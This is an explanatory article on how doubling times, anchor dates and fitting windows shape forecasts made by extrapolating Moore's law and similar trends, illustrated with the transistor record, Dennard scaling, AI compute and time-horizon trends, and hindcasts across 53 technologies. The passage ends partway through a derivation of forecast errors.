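# Extrapolating Moore's law: how doubling times and starting dates shape forecasts of transformative technology

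## What a doubling forecast is made of

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who then led research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. Forecasters have since extended it and similar trends in computing power to predict when much larger events will happen, such as a machine matching the human brain or digital technology transforming the economy.

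Technologists call this method trend extrapolation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fitting a curve to past data and extending it into the future, with success depending on the choice of a suitable curve. In computing, forecasters usually choose an exponential. The forecast then needs only four numbers: a starting level, its date, a doubling time, and the level at which the forecaster expects the event. Two people who agree about everything else can make forecasts that differ by decades if they choose different numbers.

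### Exponential growth and the date formula

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. It then takes as long to double when it is large as when it was small, and that constant interval is its doubling time. If the quantity stands at Q0 on the date t0 and doubles every d years, its level at a later date t is

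Q(t) = Q0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

Ten doublings multiply the starting level by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. On ordinary graph paper, this growth appears as a curve that stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, and it is hard to judge by eye whether such a curve is really exponential. It is easier on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, because every doubling covers the same height and takes the same time. The line's equation is log2 Q = log2 Q0 + (t − t0)/d, and its slope is 1/d. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* recounts how Moore plotted five points on paper with one logarithmic axis and drew a more or less straight line through them.

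To get a date from the line, the forecaster picks a threshold, Q*, the level of the quantity at which the event should happen. Setting Q(T) equal to Q* and solving for T gives

T = t0 + d × log2(Q*/Q0)

Here t0 is the anchor date, from which the forecaster starts counting, and log2(Q*/Q0) is the number of doublings left. If the threshold is a thousand times the starting level, about ten doublings are left (log2 of 1,000 is 9.97). The quantity then reaches the threshold in about 10 years if it doubles every 12 months, 15 years if every 18 months, and 20 years if every 24 months.

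### How far each number moves the date

Moving the anchor date by a year while holding Q0 fixed moves T by a year. If the forecaster moves the anchor a year later along the trend line and raises Q0 to match, T stays the same, because the higher starting level leaves one less year of growth to reach the target. The choice of anchor date changes T only when the same level could be assigned to several dates, as it often can in practice. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), gives the example of the 16-kilobit memory chip. Buyers could get one in 1976, but dating the chip by the volumes manufacturers shipped puts it nearer 1983. A forecast that starts from 16 kilobits shifts by about seven years depending on which date it uses.

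The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast. Adding one month to d adds one month to T for each doubling left, which is ten months for a thousandfold rise and two and a half years for a billionfold one. Larger errors are easy to find in print. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, pointed to a published chart of Intel processors whose line doubled about every 26 months, although the caption implied 18. Over ten doublings, that discrepancy adds up to more than six and a half years. Over a fixed period, an error in the doubling time changes the forecast level instead, and the effect looks far larger. Tuomi calculated that after four decades, doubling times of one year and three years lead to transistor counts about eight orders of magnitude apart.

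A tenfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast date by log2(10), or about 3.3, doubling times. That is 3.3 years if the quantity doubles every 12 months, 5 years at 18 months and 6.6 years at 24. A tenfold error in Q0 shifts the date equally in the opposite direction. Tuomi remarks in passing that order-of-magnitude errors about the physical limits of chips would shift the date of reaching them by "at most a few months", but at the 18-month doubling time popularly associated with Moore's law, the shift is five years.

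A vague threshold makes the forecast date more uncertain when the trend is slow than when it is fast. If the threshold is known only to within a factor of a thousand, the uncertainty in the date is about 20 years for a quantity that doubles every two years, but only about four years for one that doubles every five months.

### Two meanings of "starting date"

People who argue about where a forecast "starts" may mean the anchor date or the first year of the data used to estimate the doubling time. The span of those data is the fitting window. The anchor date is t0 in the formula. The fitting window affects T through d, so its effect grows with the number of doublings left.

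Suppose someone measures a quantity every two years from 2000 to 2010 and finds 1, 4, 16, 32, 64 and 128. It doubled every year until 2004 and every two years after that. Three forecasters want to predict when the quantity will be a thousand times larger than it was in 2010, and they differ only in the first year of data they use. Each fits a straight line to the logarithms by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to scattered points, and projects forward from the 2010 measurement.

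| First year of the fitting window | Fitted doubling time | Years from 2010 to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 17.5 months | 14.5 |
| 2002 | 20 months | 16.6 |
| 2004 | 24 months | 19.9 |

Dropping the two oldest measurements delays the predicted date by more than five years, even though the anchor date stays the same. A forecaster using the longest window must also choose whether to start from the measured 2010 value of 128 or from the fitted line, which gives about 172 for that year. Starting from the line brings the predicted date forward by seven months.

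Real series bend in the same way. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 and found that the transistor count doubled every 14 months in an early phase and every 25 months in a later one. Growth can also speed up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes with 50% success, measured by how long human experts need. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the longest horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days when the fit starts in 2023. A thousandfold rise would take about 5.3 years at the slower rate and 3.6 at the faster.

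Arithmetic alone can't determine which window is right. A long window averages over conditions that may no longer hold, while a short one contains few points, so a brief spurt can look like a trend. The choice also leaves room for wishful thinking. As the investor Steve Jurvetson has warned, "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". A forecast is more credible if it holds across several reasonable windows than if it depends on a particular starting year.

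### Which quantity is doubling

People now use "Moore's law" loosely for almost anything in computing that grows exponentially. Moore counted the components on a chip, including resistors and capacitors as well as transistors, while later writers count only transistors. Tuomi traces how others stretched the claim to the processing power of a chip, then to the power of whole computers, and then to the price of computing power. Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others.

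Even transistor count and transistor density, the number per square millimetre, grew at different rates, because chips became larger as well as more finely detailed. Burg and Ausubel found that chip area doubled about every 8.3 years. In the later phase, density therefore doubled only every 33 months, while the count doubled every 25.

Speed is further removed from transistor counts. A chip's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second, but the work done in each cycle varies. Tuomi notes that Intel's 8088 processor took an average of 12 cycles per instruction, while processors of around 2002 could carry out three or more instructions in a single cycle. In a whole computer, the memory, connections or software can also hold the processor back.

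Price-performance, the computing power that a unit of money buys, depends on markets as well as engineering. According to Tuomi's summary, studies available at the start of the 1990s estimated that quality-adjusted computer prices fell 20 to 30 percent a year. At that rate prices halve in two to three years, much slower than the 18-month halving that people were already quoting as Moore's law.

Forecasts about AI often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute can grow much faster than any property of a chip, because developers can buy more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from a research institute that tracks the industry, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Some forecasters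 multiply training compute by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute.

The table sets these rates side by side, with the time each would need for a thousandfold rise if it stayed constant.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Thousandfold rise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre, later phase | 33 months | 27 years | Burg and Ausubel |
| Transistors on one chip, later phase | 25 months | 21 years | Burg and Ausubel |
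| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.7 years | 17 years | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 7.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.3 years | Epoch AI |

A forecast that combines a threshold measured in training compute with a doubling time for transistor counts will be off by more than a decade, even if both figures are accurate.

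### Growth that is not exponential

The formula assumes a constant d. Many processes instead follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. The standard example, the logistic curve, obeys the equation

y′ = k × (1 − y/L) × y

where y′ is the rate of growth, k sets the early pace and L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is practically exponential. The slowdown begins at the inflection point, which for a logistic curve lies at half the ceiling. If a forecaster mistakes an S-curve for an exponential, the predicted date will be too early, and if the ceiling lies below the threshold the quantity never arrives.

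Early data do little to distinguish an exponential from an S-curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, constructed a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling. Below that point, even someone with unlimited error-free measurements could not tell which ceiling applies. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that an S-curve fitted anyway will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

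*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and places the inflection point in June 2025, five months before the newest model in the data. The paper fits the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits their logarithms, so the few longest horizons dominate the paper's result. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve, and they present a plateau as a possibility, not a forecast.

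Growth can also be super-exponential, meaning that the doubling time gets shorter. The computer scientist Jim Gray reported in *What Next?* (1999) that the price-performance of computing doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960 and every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested six long series covering storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, and their costs, and rejected a constant doubling time in every one.

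If doubling times keep shrinking, the formula gives a date that is too late. Suppose a quantity's next doubling takes 24 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The quantity then grows a thousandfold in 13 years, instead of the 20 years it would need if every doubling took 24 months. The same rule implies infinitely many doublings in the first 20 years, which is physically impossible, so this kind of growth has to break down at some point. Nagy and colleagues could not determine which super-exponential curve was right, because several matched the past about equally well but diverged widely when extended.

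### Two inferences

Even a perfect fit supports only part of a forecast. The forecaster also infers that the trend will continue until the quantity reaches Q*, and that reaching Q* will bring the predicted capability. The formula gives the date when the quantity reaches Q*, but whether the capability arrives then depends on how the two are related.

More computing power does not always bring more capability. Moore recalled that Windows 3.1 had run pretty well on his 60-megahertz computer, but many things took longer on a 196-megahertz machine with Windows 95. Clock speed had more than tripled, and the newer software had used up the gain. Conversely, a better algorithm may deliver a capability with far less computing than the forecaster thought necessary, years before the trend reaches that amount.

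A forecast requires a smaller inference when the trend measures capability directly. METR's time horizon is based on tasks that AI systems complete, and from its growth METR predicted in 2025 that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. That prediction still assumes that progress on test tasks carries over to the software work companies pay for. Forecasts based on transistors or training compute require a much larger inference, because past growth doesn't show how much computing is needed to match the brain's abilities. The forecaster has to get that number from another source, and raising it tenfold delays the forecast by 3.3 doubling times.

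## Moore's two forecasts and the transistor record

Moore avoided that difficulty because he predicted how many components a chip would hold, not how much computing a particular ability would need. He mentioned home computers and portable communications equipment as likely results but gave no dates for them. His numbers are now easy to check against sixty years of chips. Growth continued far longer than he had claimed it would, but the doubling time changed. A forecaster who started from the first microprocessor in 1971 and used the wrong version of the law would now be off by a factor of more than a hundred million.

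### The 1965 forecast

Moore (1965) wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* to persuade readers of a trade magazine that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors, resistors and other components on one piece of silicon. At the time, chips were expensive and were used mainly in military equipment.

Moore based his 1965 forecast on the cost per component. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip. In any year, therefore, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He was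 forecasting the most economical chip, which has fewer components than the largest chip a laboratory could build.

Moore's evidence was the five points on his graph. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies the Fairchild products behind them, drawing on research by David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum.

| Year | Device | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 |
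| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 |

The first of these devices is not an integrated circuit, and the last was still forthcoming when Moore drew the graph. In a 2005 conversation transcribed by the trade journal Microprocessor Report (2005), Moore recalled that "the next one coming" had about 60 components. The 1963 entry is Laws's best inference from the height of the point on the graph.

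A least-squares line through the logarithms of the five counts gives a doubling time of 12.0 months, or 11.9 months without the 1959 transistor. The last three points rise more slowly, doubling about every 14 months, and a forecast from those three alone would have been about 20,000 components for 1975. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, the count doubled nine times in the ten years to 1975, which from 58 components gives about 30,000. That is between the forecasts based on the 12-month and 14-month doubling times, and proportionally closer to the 14-month one.

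Moore's published figures do not quite fit yearly doubling either. Microprocessor Report (2004) calculated that 50 components doubling every year become 1,600 by 1970 and 51,200 by 1975, whereas Moore gave 1,000 and 65,000. Moore took the 1,000 from a plot of expected costs. The 65,000 seems to come from a line that starts with the single transistor of 1959, because sixteen yearly doublings make 65,536. That line passes through 64 in 1965, a little above the 50 components that Moore called cheapest. These discrepancies are small when converted to dates. A trend that starts from 50 in 1965 and doubles yearly reaches 1,000 about eight months early and 65,000 about four months late.

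Moore never claimed much precision. In a 1997 interview with Gibbs (*Gordon E. Moore*), he said the exact figure hadn't mattered to his argument about cheap electronics. Other well-informed people made very different forecasts at about the same time. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts that Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted in 1964 that by 1974 a single wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, would hold 250,000 logic gates. Moore, who was in the audience, thought this was ridiculous. Burg and Ausubel mention a 1964 forecast by Moore's counterpart at Texas Instruments that proved far too low. People remember Moore's forecast partly because it did well, so its success is weak evidence that extrapolating from five points usually works.

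### The revision of 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, published *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), which attributed the growth since 1959 to three factors.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| "Cleverness" in circuits and devices | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| Together | 64,000-fold | 16 |

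Moore measured the first two factors and calculated the third, cleverness, as the remainder, so it absorbed any error in the other two. By cleverness he meant wasting less of the silicon. Early chips devoted much of their area to wiring and to barriers that isolated components, and designers had learned to fill that space with working parts.

Moore expected the first two factors to go on growing as before. Chip size was limited by defects in the silicon, which manufacturers could keep reducing as long as it was worthwhile. Line widths were still about 5 micrometres, and he foresaw no basic problem in shrinking them to 1 micrometre. But he allowed for at most another fourfold gain from cleverness. The densest design of 1975, a memory built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), already left almost no wasted space to reclaim. CCDs pass packets of electric charge along a row of closely spaced gates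 and need no separate contact for each component. Moore therefore suggested that by the end of the decade the component count might double every two years instead of every year.

Moore's own breakdown suggests a slightly faster rate. Larger chips and finer lines together produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or one doubling every 21 months. His method was also better than in 1965, when he had extended a line. This time he gave a separate reason for each part of the growth to continue or stop, which let him forecast a slowdown while still describing the total as doubling every year.

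CCD memory, the device that prompted the revision, failed. Moore explained in the conversation that Microprocessor Report transcribed that traces of radioactivity in the packaging material corrupted the data, and the technology survived in cameras instead. Growth in transistor density slowed anyway, and Burg and Ausubel place the break at 1973, two years before the speech. But in a 1990s interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore said growth had slowed less quickly than he expected and had run at 18 months per doubling for a while.

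Moore's 1965 forecast concerned the chips with the lowest cost per component, while his 1975 forecast concerned the most complex chips on the market. His 1975 graph shows no chips for 1965 to 1968 because, as he later explained, no product of that period came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. Leaving out ordinary products is a reasonable way to track that limit, but including them would have made progress look much less regular.

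### Where eighteen months came from

Neither forecast contains the best-known version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months. Moore told Gibbs, "I never said 18 months." In remarks quoted by The Chip Letter, he traced the figure to Dave House, an Intel executive, who was talking about computer performance. House reasoned that transistor counts were doubling every two years while the transistors were also getting faster, so performance would double every 18 months.

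If performance is the number of transistors multiplied by their speed, House's claim requires speed to double only once every six years. The growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of performance. A transistor count that doubles every 24 months completes 1/24 of a doubling each month, and performance that doubles every 18 months completes 1/18. Speed has to make up the difference, which is 1/72 of a doubling each month.

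Other accounts of the 18-month figure differ. eWeek reported a speech in which Moore attributed it to House but described it as a claim about transistor numbers. Microprocessor Report suggested that people had taken the midpoint of 12 and 24 months. Moore's direct account is the most specific, and it explains why the figure is shorter than the two years he was then using. Once people stopped associating the figure with performance, they applied it to transistor counts, which double more slowly than that over any long period.

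### Projecting from the first microprocessor

Intel's 4004, the first microprocessor on general sale, appeared in 1971 with about 2,300 transistors. The table shows that number projected to 2025 at each of the three doubling times, and the year in which each projection passes 208 billion, the count for one of the largest processors of 2025.

| Doubling time | Doublings, 1971–2025 | Transistors in 2025 | Year the line passes 208 billion |
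|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 54 | 4 × 10^19 | 1997 |
| 18 months | 36 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 2011 |
| 24 months | 27 | 3 × 10^11 | 2024 |

The processor with 208 billion transistors is Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a chip for AI work. It has two dies, which are separately made pieces of silicon, joined in one package, and each die has 104 billion transistors. Nvidia's next design, Rubin, introduced in 2026, has 336 billion transistors, again spread over more than one die. The 24-month line gives 309 billion for 2025 and 437 billion for 2026, so both fall somewhat below it. Over the 54 years since the 4004, the Blackwell package implies a doubling time of 24.5 months and a single Blackwell die implies 25.5, so the choice between counting a die and counting a package changes the estimate by only one month.

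One processor lies far above the line. In 2024 Cerebras introduced a chip that takes up almost a whole wafer and has 4 trillion transistors. It has so many because its area is about 46,000 square millimetres, more than fifty times that of a Blackwell die, though its transistors are less densely packed. Even this chip has only a fortieth of the transistors that the 18-month line gives for 2025. No manufacturer could attempt the 4 × 10^19 transistors that the 12-month line gives, which would cover about a third of a square kilometre at the density of a Blackwell die.

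A good doubling time can still give a poor forecast if the forecaster starts from the wrong year. In 2004 Microprocessor Report started with 50 components in 1965, doubled the count every 24 months, and got 37 million for 2004. The Intel processors it listed had between 125 million and 592 million transistors. Starting from the 4004 in 1971, the same doubling time gives 213 million, well within that range. The two projections run parallel, five years apart, because the industry doubled its counts roughly every year between 1965 and 1971. Applying the 1975 rate from 1965 onwards leaves out most of that early growth, and the projection never makes it up.

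### Waves in the density record

The 24-month line is an average over half a century, and Burg and Ausubel's density series shows that growth was uneven within that time. The series includes only the densest chip from each year, and it ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014.

They compared three descriptions of these data. The first was Moore's law as usually told, with one exponential phase up to the early 1970s and a slower one afterwards, doubling every 17 and 33 months. This model put density too low for every year after 1998, and its errors came in long runs on the same side of the line, which indicates that the shape is wrong. The second was the sum of two S-curves. The third was the sum of six:

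T(t) = Σ Ki / (1 + e^(−ri(t − τi)))

Here T is density, and each wave i has its own ceiling Ki, growth rate ri and midpoint τi, the date at which it reaches half its ceiling. To compare models of different complexity, Burg and Ausubel used the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The exponential model scored −26, the two-wave model −40 and the six-wave model −46.

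| Midpoint of wave | Years from 10% to 90% of its ceiling | Ceiling, transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | 8–10 million |

The last ceiling in the table comes from the paper's confidence interval, because the printed estimate lies far outside that interval and is probably a misprint. Burg and Ausubel summarise the pattern as at least tenfold growth within about six years, followed by at least three years of almost no growth. They link the waves to particular technologies, such as the silicon gate around 1971 and the use of deep-ultraviolet light to print circuits in the 1990s. They also think the pauses make economic sense, since a manufacturer needs time to earn back the cost of one generation of technology before paying for the next.

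The pattern affects any forecast based on a short stretch of data. Suppose density rises tenfold in six years and then stays flat for three. Forecasters who fit trends to different parts of this cycle will disagree about when density will reach a thousand times its present level.

| Fitting window | Apparent doubling time | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| The six years of growth | 22 months | 18 years |
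| The full nine years | 33 months | 27 years |
| The three-year pause | No growth | Never |

The first forecaster has six years of consistent data, but the forecast is nine years too early. The third concludes that Moore's law has ended. Only a fit to the full cycle gives a doubling time of 33 months, the same figure Burg and Ausubel obtained for the whole period after 1973. The period used to fit this kind of series should therefore cover several waves, or at least start and end at the same stage of a wave.

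The six waves are less certain than the long-run average. The model has 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly observations, and Burg and Ausubel acknowledge the risk of overfitting, in which a model matches random variation in its data. They also chose their starting values with an algorithm that searched for steep stretches followed by flat ones, which made it likely to find that pattern. The broader result, that a constant doubling time fits the later data badly, depends less on these choices.

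Burg and Ausubel then fitted another S-curve to the midpoints of the six waves and projected that density would saturate after one or possibly two more waves. They call this step speculative, and it rests on only six points. Their expectation that another wave was due has held up well. The machines that print advanced chips can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once, so a Blackwell die has at least 120 million transistors per square millimetre, more than ten times the ceiling of the sixth wave. This implies that density doubled every 34 to 37 months between 2013 and Blackwell's launch in 2024. The comparison is rough because it is between Intel's general-purpose processors and another manufacturer's graphics chip, but it suggests that the slower long-run rate lasted another decade.

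### Why speed stopped following the count

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Moore had noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for this, which engineers now call Dennard scaling.

The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. If a manufacturer reduces every length and the voltage to 0.7 times their former values, each transistor takes up about half the area, has 0.7 times the capacitance and can switch 1.4 times as often. It then uses about half the power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5), so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as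 fast, without getting hotter.

The scheme depends on lowering the voltage with each generation. This becomes difficult below about one volt, because a transistor designed for a very low voltage does not switch off completely and leaks current. If the voltage stays fixed, the same calculation gives a power per transistor of 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. The transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. The Chip Letter dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006.

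Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds nearly steady and using the extra transistors to add processor cores. Extra cores help only with tasks that software can divide into parts that run at the same time. To avoid overheating, some chips must also keep part of their circuitry switched off at any moment, a problem engineers call dark silicon.

A 1990s chart published with the interview in Semiconductor Digest extended existing trends by 15 years and projected microprocessors with a billion transistors running at 10 gigahertz. By about 2012, ordinary desktop processors had more than a billion transistors but ran at less than 4 gigahertz. Moore had warned in the same interview that lowering the voltage would stop working somewhere below a volt. House's 18-month figure had depended on transistors getting faster, so it lost its basis even though transistor counts kept growing.

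### Density, cost and packaging in 2025 and 2026

Growth in the count slowed as well. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the company's last two generations of manufacturing technology had each taken closer to two and a half years than two. Over a decade, doubling every two and a half years produces a 16-fold increase, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years.

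The name of a chip generation doesn't measure how densely its transistors are packed. A "5-nanometre" chip has a spacing of 48 nanometres between transistor gates and 36 nanometres between its finest wires, according to an industry roadmap cited by The Chip Letter. A forecaster who treated the names as measurements would overestimate past progress and expect chips to reach the limit set by the size of atoms too soon.

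Recent gains in density have been small. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production on its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. The company says that, for a chip with a typical mix of circuits, this process is about 15 percent denser than its 3-nanometre process. At 15 percent per two-year generation, density would take about ten years to double. Memory cells, which fill a large part of many processors, have been especially hard to shrink.

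Cost was central to Moore's original argument, and Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". With a 15 percent gain in density, the cost per transistor falls only if the price of a finished wafer rises by less than 15 percent. Chip makers do not publish these prices, and press estimates for the 2-nanometre process disagree, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether its transistors are cheaper than those made with the previous process. Equipment costs are rising. The Chip Letter reports a price of $275 million for the first of a new type of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

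Manufacturers now add transistors mainly by joining dies. A Blackwell die is already about as large as a lithography machine can expose, so Nvidia could double the number of transistors only by putting a second die beside it. Moore raised this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged circuits. Packaging lets the number of transistors in a product grow after growth in density has slowed, but a buyer pays for all the additional silicon and has to power it. A forecast that assumes twice the transistors will cost the same, as they once did, will therefore underestimate the cost.

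These differences explain how, in September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could declare Moore's law dead while Intel's, Pat Gelsinger, called it alive and well. The number of transistors per package still doubles roughly every two years, but density grows more slowly, and the cost per transistor may no longer be falling steadily.

Predictions that the trend will stop have a poor record, including some of Moore's. In the 1990s he passed on a colleague's estimate that transistors would reach a fundamental limit, at a size of 0.05 micrometres, around 2017. After that he expected the count to double only every four or five years, through larger chips. In 2003 he thought ten more years "probably straightforward" (Kanellos, 2003, *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*). In 2015 he said he saw the law dying "in the next decade or so", because transistors were approaching the size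 of atoms (Courtland, 2015, *The Law That's Not a Law*). He added that earlier apparent limits had kept moving further away as engineers approached them. By 2025 his 2015 prediction was partly right, since shrinking transistors had become slow and expensive, though it had not stopped.

### How far planning kept the law true

Many people in the industry believe the trend lasted because companies based their plans on it, and Moore came to agree. He told Gibbs in 1997 that firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, "so they put the effort in to make it happen". Intel was then spending about $2.5 billion a year on research and development, and Moore estimated the industry's total at $20 billion to $30 billion. In 2015 he told Courtland that the law had almost driven the industry instead of just recording its progress.

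A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software, and customers with products ready for the chips. These depend on different companies, none of which wants to invest years before the others are ready. A widely accepted doubling time gives them a common schedule. The American industry association formalised it in published roadmaps, and *The real cost of sequencing* describes chip makers using the law to plan their research cycles. The Chip Letter adds that the pace had to be suitable, because aiming for faster progress would have risked technical failure, while slower progress would have given customers too little reason to buy new chips and so fund the next generation.

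Competition made it hard for chipmakers to depart from Moore's schedule, because they could lose money by falling behind it or by trying to get ahead of it. Moore joked to Gibbs that his law was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese semiconductor industry, because each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last and Japanese firms could see what to build next. In the race for the 64-kilobit chip around 1980, those firms improved their proven 16-kilobit designs. Most American companies tried more ambitious changes and arrived almost two years later, after prices had fallen.

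But planning cannot explain the whole record. The fastest growth came between 1959 and 1975, before the industry had roadmaps and when few people paid attention to Moore's forecast. Planning also could not overcome physical limits. Intel had more reason than anyone to keep to two years per generation, but it still slipped to two and a half. The industry also expected clock speeds to keep rising, but heat prevented it. Microprocessor Report also objects that people changed the doubling time whenever the data departed from it, which made the law look more accurate than any single version had been.

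The evidence suggests that chip makers could improve their products at close to the expected pace, and that a shared target kept them investing steadily and at the same time. Planning helps explain why growth was so regular after 1975, but not why a two-year doubling time was achievable.

An industry's plans are useful evidence for forecasters over the period they cover, because companies that have already ordered factories and machines for the next two generations are likely to build something close to what they have announced. The plans are weak evidence about the decades after that, and they don't support extrapolating other quantities that no industry has organised itself to deliver. In 2005, after forty years of growth, Moore said he saw no end to the trend, but that he could only see "a decade or so ahead".

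## How trend forecasts fared for 53 technologies

Moore's law is a single trend that became famous because it lasted. To learn how reliable such trends are in general, researchers need to test forecasts made without hindsight for many technologies, including dull ones. They can do this by hindcasting, which means extending a trend using only the data up to some past year, then comparing the result with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this thousands of times with the costs of 53 technologies. The trends generally continued, and a fairly simple formula predicted the size of the errors.

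### The technologies and the hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly unit costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are hardware: transistors, DRAM (a computer's main memory), hard disks and laser diodes. The rest include solar panels, DNA sequencing, cars, beer and milk.

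| Technology | Average yearly change in log cost | Time for cost to halve | Typical yearly shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 14 months | 0.32 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 17 months | 0.24 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 18 months | 0.38 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 7 years | 0.15 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 35 years | 0.02 |

The logarithms are natural, so a change of −0.50 means cost falls by about 39 percent in a year. The typical shock is the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

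Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Across the 53 technologies, the typical shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. Dividing a cost error by the yearly improvement gives the error in the forecast date. On this relationship, one typical shock moves the date by 10 to 12 months, whether costs fall by 10 or 40 percent a year. Transistors improved more steadily than most, and a typical shock moves their date by about six months.

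For the hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of a record, averaged the five yearly changes, and used that average to forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the window forward by a year and repeated this until the record ran out. This gave 6,391 forecasts. Long records produce far more forecasts than short ones, and the 79-year record for milk accounts for about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond found that the results were much the same when every technology had equal weight.

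### A fixed line or a random walk

The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of the data. In statistical terms, with y(t) for the logarithm of cost in year t, this assumes

y(t) = y0 + μt + e(t)

where μ is the yearly trend and e(t) is a random deviation that lasts only one year. If cost is unusually high this year, it should be back near the line next year.

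Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In this model, each year's cost starts from last year's and moves by the average change μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n(t). The cost has no tendency to return to an earlier trend line, so shocks accumulate.

The models differ in where a forecast starts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted a fixed line to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Costs had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive. The last observation was well above the line, so they forecast a sharp drop in cost for the next year. A random-walk forecast would have started from the last observed cost and carried the rise forward permanently. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially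 a few years ahead.

The difference in the error bars is larger. Suppose costs follow a random walk whose yearly shocks have standard deviation s, and someone fits a straight line to 21 yearly values. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the standard regression formula gives an error of about 1.8s. Even the best forecast from the same data has an error of 6.3s, so the regression's error bars are less than a third as wide as they should be. The formula includes only one year's deviation at the target date, although 20 years of shocks will have accumulated by then. It also overstates how precisely the data determine the slope, because it treats 21 related values as independent.

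### How the error grows

The error formula for the random walk follows from a few steps. Starting from the present year t, the cost h years ahead will be

y(t+h) = y(t) + μh + the sum of the next h shocks

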